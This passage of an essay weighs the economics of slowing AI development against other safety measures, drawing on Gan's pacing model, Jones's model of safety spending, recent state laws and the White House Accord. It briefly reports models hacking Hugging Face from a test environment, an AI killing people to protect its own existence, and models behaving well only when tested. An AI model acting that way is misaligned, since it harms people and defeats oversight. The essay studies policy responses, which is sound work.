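Dave Karpf makes this criticism more fully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first. When Amodei published the essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, and he did not propose delaying that. Karpf argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt testing that it already does.

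Karpf also mentions that Anthropic claims a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. That is close to the annual output of the United States and well over a hundred times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to that output each year. A company can hope for revenue on that scale only if AI does a large share of the work that people do now, though a potential market is not a sales forecast. Investors who believe the figure have a strong reason to oppose a slowdown, unless they expect Anthropic to gain more from weaker competition than it loses from the delay.

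The proposal can be sound even if the motive behind it is commercial. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, common rules benefit both the companies in a dangerous race and everyone else. A commercial motive is a better reason to doubt details such as who employs the evaluators. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn much less than Anthropic's staff to apply for jobs there eventually, and he does not consider them independent if Anthropic's backers pay them well. The principles Amodei published in November partly address these objections, because they would legally require embedded evaluators.

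### Lost productivity and lost investment

A slowdown could reduce output in two largely separate ways. It would delay better models and the productivity gains they bring. It could also discourage companies from building data centres, which would reduce spending immediately, even if AI never raised productivity.

The best available figures for the second loss come from the forecasting firm Capital Economics, which studied a fall in AI investment from any cause. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that such a fall could cut US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly $100 billion over a year. His colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services stays firm. Data centres take so long to build that current projects would probably continue,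 much of the equipment comes from abroad, and technology companies have hired relatively few people. Taiwan and Korea, which supply the equipment, would probably suffer more.

Falling share prices could make the loss bigger, because American households that own shares would feel poorer and spend less. But a slowdown would not cause the whole loss. Capital Economics already expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028.

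Whether lost investment or delayed productivity does more harm depends on the growth forecast. On Acemoglu's forecast, a one-year delay lowers output by only 0.066 percent in any one year, so a fall in investment would hurt more at first. With growth of 30 percent, the delayed productivity would matter about 70 times as much. Pacing might not reduce investment much, since it limits how AI companies improve their models, not how many customers they serve. If businesses are still learning to use today's models, AI companies will need more data centres to run them.

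### Four ways to slow an AI company

Few of the replies to Amodei try to measure how much a slowdown would improve safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan tries to do this for a single company. The paper's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data, so its results show what would follow if those judgments were right.

The AI Futures Project lists four options for pacing a company. The last column shows what Gan thinks a regulator would have to observe.

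| Option | The project's example | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How the company divides its computing power |
| Older models for AI research | Research uses models from nine months earlier | Which models the researchers use |
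| A limit on risk | 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The pause in the table would do little for safety by itself. In Gan's model, AI systems already in use remain dangerous, so state risk builds up while safety research does not advance. He therefore studies another version, in which the company moves the freed computing power into safety research, as Amodei's argument suggests.

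Rules about computing power are easier to check than a limit on risk, but they leave the level of danger uncertain. A limit on risk is meant to ensure a known level of safety, however long the company needs to reach it. But nobody can measure existential risk to within 1 percent a month, so the limit is only as reliable as the assessors' judgment.

The example limit of 1 percent a month is also less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed at the limit for 30 months would have a 26 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and two such companies would have a combined chance of 45 percent. Under Jones's rule, a hazard rate of 12 percent a year would be acceptable only if AI raised consumption by more than 72 percent a year.

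### The risk ceiling and the deadline

Gan models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company uses half its computing power to improve its models, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. In the model, the probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, is 75 percent over the 18 months, or an average hazard rate of about 8 percent a month.

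The regulator promises to keep risk to at most about 1 percent a month and to delay no level of AI by more than 12 months compared with development at full speed. The 12-month limit reflects the lead over a rival country. The AI Futures Project thinks the closest rival is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The limit applies to every level of AI because the rival could overtake the leader at any point.

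Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. Gan's main assumption about productivity is that each halving takes about three months if all the company's computing power goes to safety research. At that rate, the whole task takes 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 more that the deadline allows.

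Let $a$ be the productivity of safety research as a fraction of that assumption. The company can keep both promises only if

$$\frac{17.2}{a} \le 30$$

so $a$ must be at least 0.57. The table applies the same reasoning to other cases. The figures for lower full-speed risks assume that every model is less dangerous by the same proportion.

| Case | Months of safety research at Gan's assumed productivity | Months available | Lowest productivity that could work |
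|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 17.2 | 30 | 0.57 |
| Only 6 months of delay allowed | 17.2 | 24 | 0.72 |
| 24 months of delay allowed | 17.2 | 42 | 0.41 |
| A ceiling half as high | 20.1 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Full-speed risk of 25 percent | 10.5 | 30 | 0.35 |
| Full-speed risk of 5 percent | 3.2 | 30 | 0.11 |

Halving the ceiling adds only about three months of work, but halving the productivity of safety research doubles the total from 17.2 months to more than 34. The company would then have to break one of the promises, either by staying below the ceiling and letting the rival catch up or by meeting the deadline and accepting more danger. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and the regulator must write the rule before finding out. Amodei's argument that current models are far better to study than those of 2023 is a reason for optimism, but the regulator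 cannot derive a productivity figure from it.

A growth forecast affects how firm the deadline needs to be. If AI adds little to growth, a country loses little income by being overtaken for a year, and a regulator could allow 24 months of delay unless there were military reasons not to. If growth is explosive, missing the deadline is more serious, and the regulator needs to be more confident that safety research will work.

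### Learning first and developing later

These are minimum figures, because a company also needs computing power to develop its models. In Gan's solution, the company spends the first year on safety research alone, while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the full-speed development path exactly one year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into more safety research. This plan requires productivity at most 21 percent above the minimum, or about 0.69 in the main scenario, so a better plan could improve on it only slightly.

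If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from the company's AI over five years. If the regulator could be confident that safety research was as productive as in Gan's main assumption, 7.5 months of learning would be enough and customers would lose only 4.1 percent. Evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable even before the research made any model safer.

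The 13 percent figure is the five-year loss for a company that spends all its computing power on safety and development for the first 30 months and provides no services to customers in that time. The loss is this small because Gan expects computing power to quadruple every year and the value of AI services to rise with its square root, so that value doubles every year even if the models do not improve. The first 30 months then account for only about 15 percent of the five-year total, and better models later reduce that share further. If the value of AI services stayed constant, the company would lose half of the total.

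Gan also assumes that the company's computing power keeps growing while it has no customers. A company that depends on sales would have trouble paying for new chips. Investment would fall, as in Capital Economics' scenario, leaving less computing power for both development and safety research. A plan that kept some customers would avoid part of this problem but would need more productive safety research.

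Gan does not say whether the added safety is worth the loss. Jones's second model can be used for a rough estimate, based on a one-year delay of an AI that would raise growth to 30 percent and leave mortality unchanged. With log utility, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1.3 percentage points. Gan's plan lowers the risk of losing control by 67 points, so it would meet this threshold if even one loss of control in 50 led to extinction. If the full-speed risk of losing control were 5 percent and fell in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 4.5 points, and more than a quarter of losses of control would have to lead to extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, about one in 18 would be enough in the 5 percent case.

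## Safety measures defended under both economic forecasts

Amodei's slowdown would forgo little output if growth is low, but a great deal if growth is explosive. Other safety measures would slow AI much less, and people who disagree completely about AI's economic impact support some of them.

### The 2025 statement of common ground

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates rapidly as a result. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), the scenario has AI agents surpassing people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China entering an arms race. In the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which makes nearly the opposite forecast.

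Members of both groups spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Neither side changed its view of the long run, so the statement is not a compromise between the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in their guide in AI as Normal Technology why a middle ground with AI 2027 is hard to find.

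Both sides expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, until somebody builds "strong AGI", systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper. Both also accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the results would not be normal. They disagree about whether it will arrive that soon. The three members of the AI 2027 team gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world.

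The two sides agree on a good deal of policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, accept independent audits during and after training, and protect whistleblowers.
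- Governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Rapid self-improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The two sides still disagree about whether other ways of controlling AI could make up for imperfect alignment once AI becomes superhuman, and the AI 2027 team doubts that they could.

Some of the shared predictions now look wrong. For example, both groups expected that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem has already contradicted that. Their agreement on policy is more likely to hold because it doesn't depend on slow progress. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to share information so that other institutions can adapt, while the AI 2027 team wants outsiders to notice if AI starts to improve itself. The same incident report can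 serve both purposes. A government can adopt a measure without deciding which forecast is right if the measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks under both.

### How much safety spending is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build a dangerous AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He had earlier studied whether to run such an AI at all. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to nearly 6 percent of GDP a year. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent, though Jones concedes that nobody has shown that this was the right amount to give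 up.

The $100,000 assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones's model drops this assumption by making extinction risk fall with spending $x$:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\varphi$ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and $\alpha$ measures how effectively each dollar reduces it. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent over the next decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the model's optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

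Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, it was at least 1 percent of GDP in 86 percent of the simulations. These results give no weight to future generations.

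But the calculation appears to leave out most of the cost. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the model counts ten years of spending toward reducing the risk but subtracts the welfare lost in only one of those years. In the main case, spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at Jones's value of life. If the model subtracted the losses from all ten years, the same inputs would justify no spending, and far fewer than 65 percent of the simulations would support spending 1 percent of GDP. The extinction risk would have to be about 2.6 percent to justify spending 1 percent of GDP, and 10 percent to justify spending 15.8 percent.

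Jones's conclusion could still be right, because many experts think the risk is higher than he assumes. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. A simpler test doesn't use the model. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about one in 1,200. If the risk is 1 percent, the spending has to reduce it by about a twelfth.

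Growth has little effect on this test. It makes the future more valuable, but in Jones's utility function even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life by only about 22 percent, which would lower the required risk reduction from 0.085 to 0.07 points. Doubling people's remaining years would lower it further, to about 0.04. Growth doesn't change how much of the risk spending can remove or how effective each dollar is. A forecast of rapid AI progress implies that the danger will come sooner, which leaves fewer years to spend money on reducing it.

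The growth forecast matters more to the assumption that companies will build AI anyway. If Acemoglu is right, AI raises output by an average of about 0.36 percent over its first decade, so spending 1 percent of GDP on making it safe would cost nearly three times what AI is worth. At 30 percent growth, by contrast, the economy adds 1 percent of GDP every two weeks. People who expect low growth should prefer to do without new AI if they also believe it carries a 1 percent extinction risk and governments could prevent it from being built.

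Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that AI catastrophe has no past cases applies to the risk figures, since a survey of researchers can't supply such cases. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans describes the fear behind Jones's question, that a superintelligent AI might kill people to protect its own existence. Someone who finds this implausible will put the risk well below 1 percent, and in Jones's model the optimal spending is zero if the risk is 0.1 percent.

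The effectiveness of spending is even harder to estimate. One percent of US GDP is now about $340 billion a year, and there is no evidence that safety researchers could use that much money well. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. To raise 1 percent of GDP, the tax would have to collect the equivalent of about 40 percent of what companies now spend on data centres and their equipment. That would slow AI considerably, regardless of what the research achieved.

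### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and creates a way for companies and the public to report dangerous incidents, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists loss of control of a model as a reportable incident if it causes injury or major property damage. The law sets no minimum level of safety. Developers only have to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

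New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, SB 315, follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois goes further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Internal use matters because OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face from a test environment rather than from a product on sale.

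The White House Accord includes some of the same measures but has no legal force. President Trump signed it in September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for SpaceX. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls are meant to prevent harms such as models hacking other systems, but that the government announced no means of enforcement.

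According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since set dates. Each will form a safety monitoring team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Those auditors would start a year before the Illinois requirement begins, but they have no deadline to finish.

### What safety rules cost the US lead

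Opponents of such rules worry that they help China. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the damage, starting from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. He estimated that similar tests would cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and extra complexity would bring the total closer to 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

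If the rules raised costs by 2 percent, the United States could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large. Alexander assumes that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, so on his figures the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. He points out that allowing China to buy advanced American chips could reduce the advantage to about two to one.

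Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that the direct cost is the wrong thing to measure. It points to Facebook, where lawyers make up about 2.5 percent of staff but slow the company by much more. Compliance work may also put off talented researchers, and rules tend to expand once an agency exists to apply them. These are reasonable objections, though the essay offers no alternative figure. If rules slowed American research by 10 percent, the United States would lose more than five weeks of progress each year. Five weeks of lead are worth about 2.4 percent of output at 30 percent growth, but less than 0.01 percent under Acemoglu's forecast.

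The higher cost therefore matters mainly if growth is explosive or the lead has military value. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that electricity made Edison rich without changing the balance of power, and that every developed country now has electric light. Strange Loop Canon similarly accepts that losing a race for ordinary AI would leave America in roughly Europe's position, but that the loss would be permanent if the AI were godlike.

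On the low-growth view, the rules that harm the economy are those that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI. Alexander cites a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and firms to assess whether their AI systems discriminate. SB 53 and its successors apply to only a handful of AI developers, so they hardly affect adoption.

### Seven measures under each forecast

A government's regret is what it loses by planning for one forecast when the other turns out to be right. In the table, the low-growth column describes a government that adopted the measure because it expected explosive growth, and the explosive-growth column describes one that adopted a version suited to low growth. The entries are inferences from the laws, estimates and models above, not published findings.

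| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Regret if growth proves low | Regret if growth proves explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Earlier warning of danger inside AI companies | Staff time, some delay | Wasted paperwork | Reports arrive too late |
| Outside audits | A check on companies' own reports | Fees, delay, access to secrets | Slightly slower development | Yearly audits miss whole generations of models |
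| Protection of model weights | Fewer stolen models | Security staff, less convenient research | Small, since companies guard valuable models anyway | A theft erases a lead or spreads a dangerous model |
| Safety research | Safer models | Anything up to 1% of GDP a year | Large at 1% of GDP, tiny at a thousandth of that | Methods are not ready in time |
| Resilience to misuse | Less damage from attacks | Better defences for hospitals, power grids and laboratories | Small, since criminals attack them anyway | Defences are too weak |
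| Preparing to verify a pause | A joint pause becomes possible | Chip tracking, training inspectors, some secrecy | Tools that nobody needs for a pause | Small if the tools are ready in time |
| An immediate one-year pause | Time for safety work | Delayed AI, enforcement | About $220 billion over ten years | 21% of output while fast growth lasts |

### Disclosure and audits

A rule that slowed AI development by 1 percent for a year would delay it by less than four days. Jones's model of a one-year delay can be used to estimate roughly how much the rule would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. At 30 percent growth, it would have to lower the risk by one in 40,000 with a risk aversion of 2, or by one in 7,700 with log utility. On Acemoglu's forecast and a risk aversion of 2, one in five million would be enough. A single report that led a company to fix a dangerous flaw could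 plausibly lower the risk by more than that.

If the slowdown is 10 percent, as critics claim, the thresholds at 30 percent growth rise to one in 4,000 and one in 770. With log utility, the rule would then have to remove about an eighth of a 1 percent risk. That is a large reduction to expect from disclosure, so the case for it depends on keeping the slowdown small.

Existing laws are better suited to slow progress than to fast progress. If automated researchers made ten years of progress in one, as Aschenbrenner predicts, California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would cover five months of progress at the old speed, and the year between Illinois audits would cover a decade. Audits at fixed stages of training, which both groups support in their common-ground statement, would keep up with faster progress better than audits at fixed dates.

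The Illinois audits are also narrow. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor reports whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for safety frameworks and recommends improvements. A company could promise little in its framework and pass. Fines will not deter much either, since $3 million is 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told Associated Press that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Even weak audits could give a later government the information it needed to write stricter rules.

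### Weights, research and resilience

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the Illinois law requires a developer's framework to cover how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and employees. Alexander notes that SB 53 has a similar requirement. He argues that such rules may even increase the American lead, because a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI is also harder for a Chinese spy to break into.

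Strange Loop Canon doubts that rules requiring companies to secure their model weights would achieve much, because companies already protect weights worth billions of dollars and Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stealing them. If companies already do most of what the rules require, the rules would also cost them little. But a company counts only its own losses from a theft, not the harm a stolen model could do to other people, so it will probably protect its weights less than society would like, whether growth is low or explosive. The rules apply only to unreleased weights, so they would still allow the open models that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

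Safety research can be defended under both forecasts at a modest scale, but not at the scale Jones proposes. If growth and danger both turn out to be low, a country that spends 1 percent of GDP a year will have wasted more than AI added to its output. A thousandth of that amount is about $340 million a year, or a dollar per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, this smaller budget is worthwhile as long as each year's spending lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Someone who puts the total risk at only one in 10,000 could support it if each year's research removed a thousandth of that risk.

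A small programme would also produce evidence about how effective safety research is. Both Jones's estimate and Gan's model of pacing lack a figure for this. Some safety work would happen without public money. Strange Loop Canon regards much of it as ordinary engineering, since customers want models that do what they ask. Public money is therefore most useful for research that no customer will pay for, such as ways to identify a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

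Resilience would be the least regretted measure if growth is low, because hospitals and power companies already need protection from hackers. Its total cost is unknown and falls on thousands of organisations instead of a few rich AI companies. Governments can help by coordinating defences that AI companies cannot install themselves, a role the common-ground statement gives them. The statement also supports the spread of AI through the economy, partly because defenders can use AI too. If growth is explosive, attackers may improve faster than a small hospital can replace its computers, so resilience cannot be the only protection.

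### Verification and an immediate pause

A government can prepare to verify a pause without deciding to have one. Alexander's example is a chip that reports its location. Inspectors would need such chips to monitor an international pause, but the United States could use them immediately to stop chips from being smuggled to China. That use makes them worth investing in even for people who expect low growth and never want a pause.

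Preparing the tools for a future pause can also be very valuable. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a joint pause becomes necessary, and that it would then lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point but could happen only if the tools exist. Preparing them reduces the overall risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $5,000 a person at Jones's value of life. By Alexander's figures, one percent of the cost of training GPT-6 is at most a few dollars per American. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but even a chance of one in 10,000 would justify the expense. Delay is also a problem because an agreement becomes harder to keep as both sides gain computing power.

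The main objection to tracking every advanced chip is that it would give governments a new way to control who can use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor already fear that safety rules will concentrate power. The common-ground statement supports government expertise and transparency but does not propose a pause or the systems needed to carry one out. Designers could reduce the danger by recording where chips are but not what their owners do with them, although inspectors would eventually need some information about use to enforce a pause.

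The cost of an immediate pause depends most on the growth forecast. Under Acemoglu's forecast, a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify a one-year pause, but many people who expect low growth think the total risk is even smaller than that reduction. If growth is 30 percent and the extinction risk from AI is 5 percent, the pause would have to remove about a twentieth of that risk to be justified, assuming a risk aversion of 2, or about a quarter, assuming log utility. Reductions of that size are possible, but nobody knows how much safer a year of research would make AI.

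These thresholds also depend on everyone stopping. Alexander observes that most advocates of an AI pause, including the campaign group Pause AI, are asking for an enforceable international treaty. Without inspectors and trackable chips, a pause that began today would either bind only the countries that chose to stop or rely on trust between rivals. So even someone who wants a pause as soon as possible has reason to develop verification tools first, unless they expect the danger to arrive before the tools are ready.
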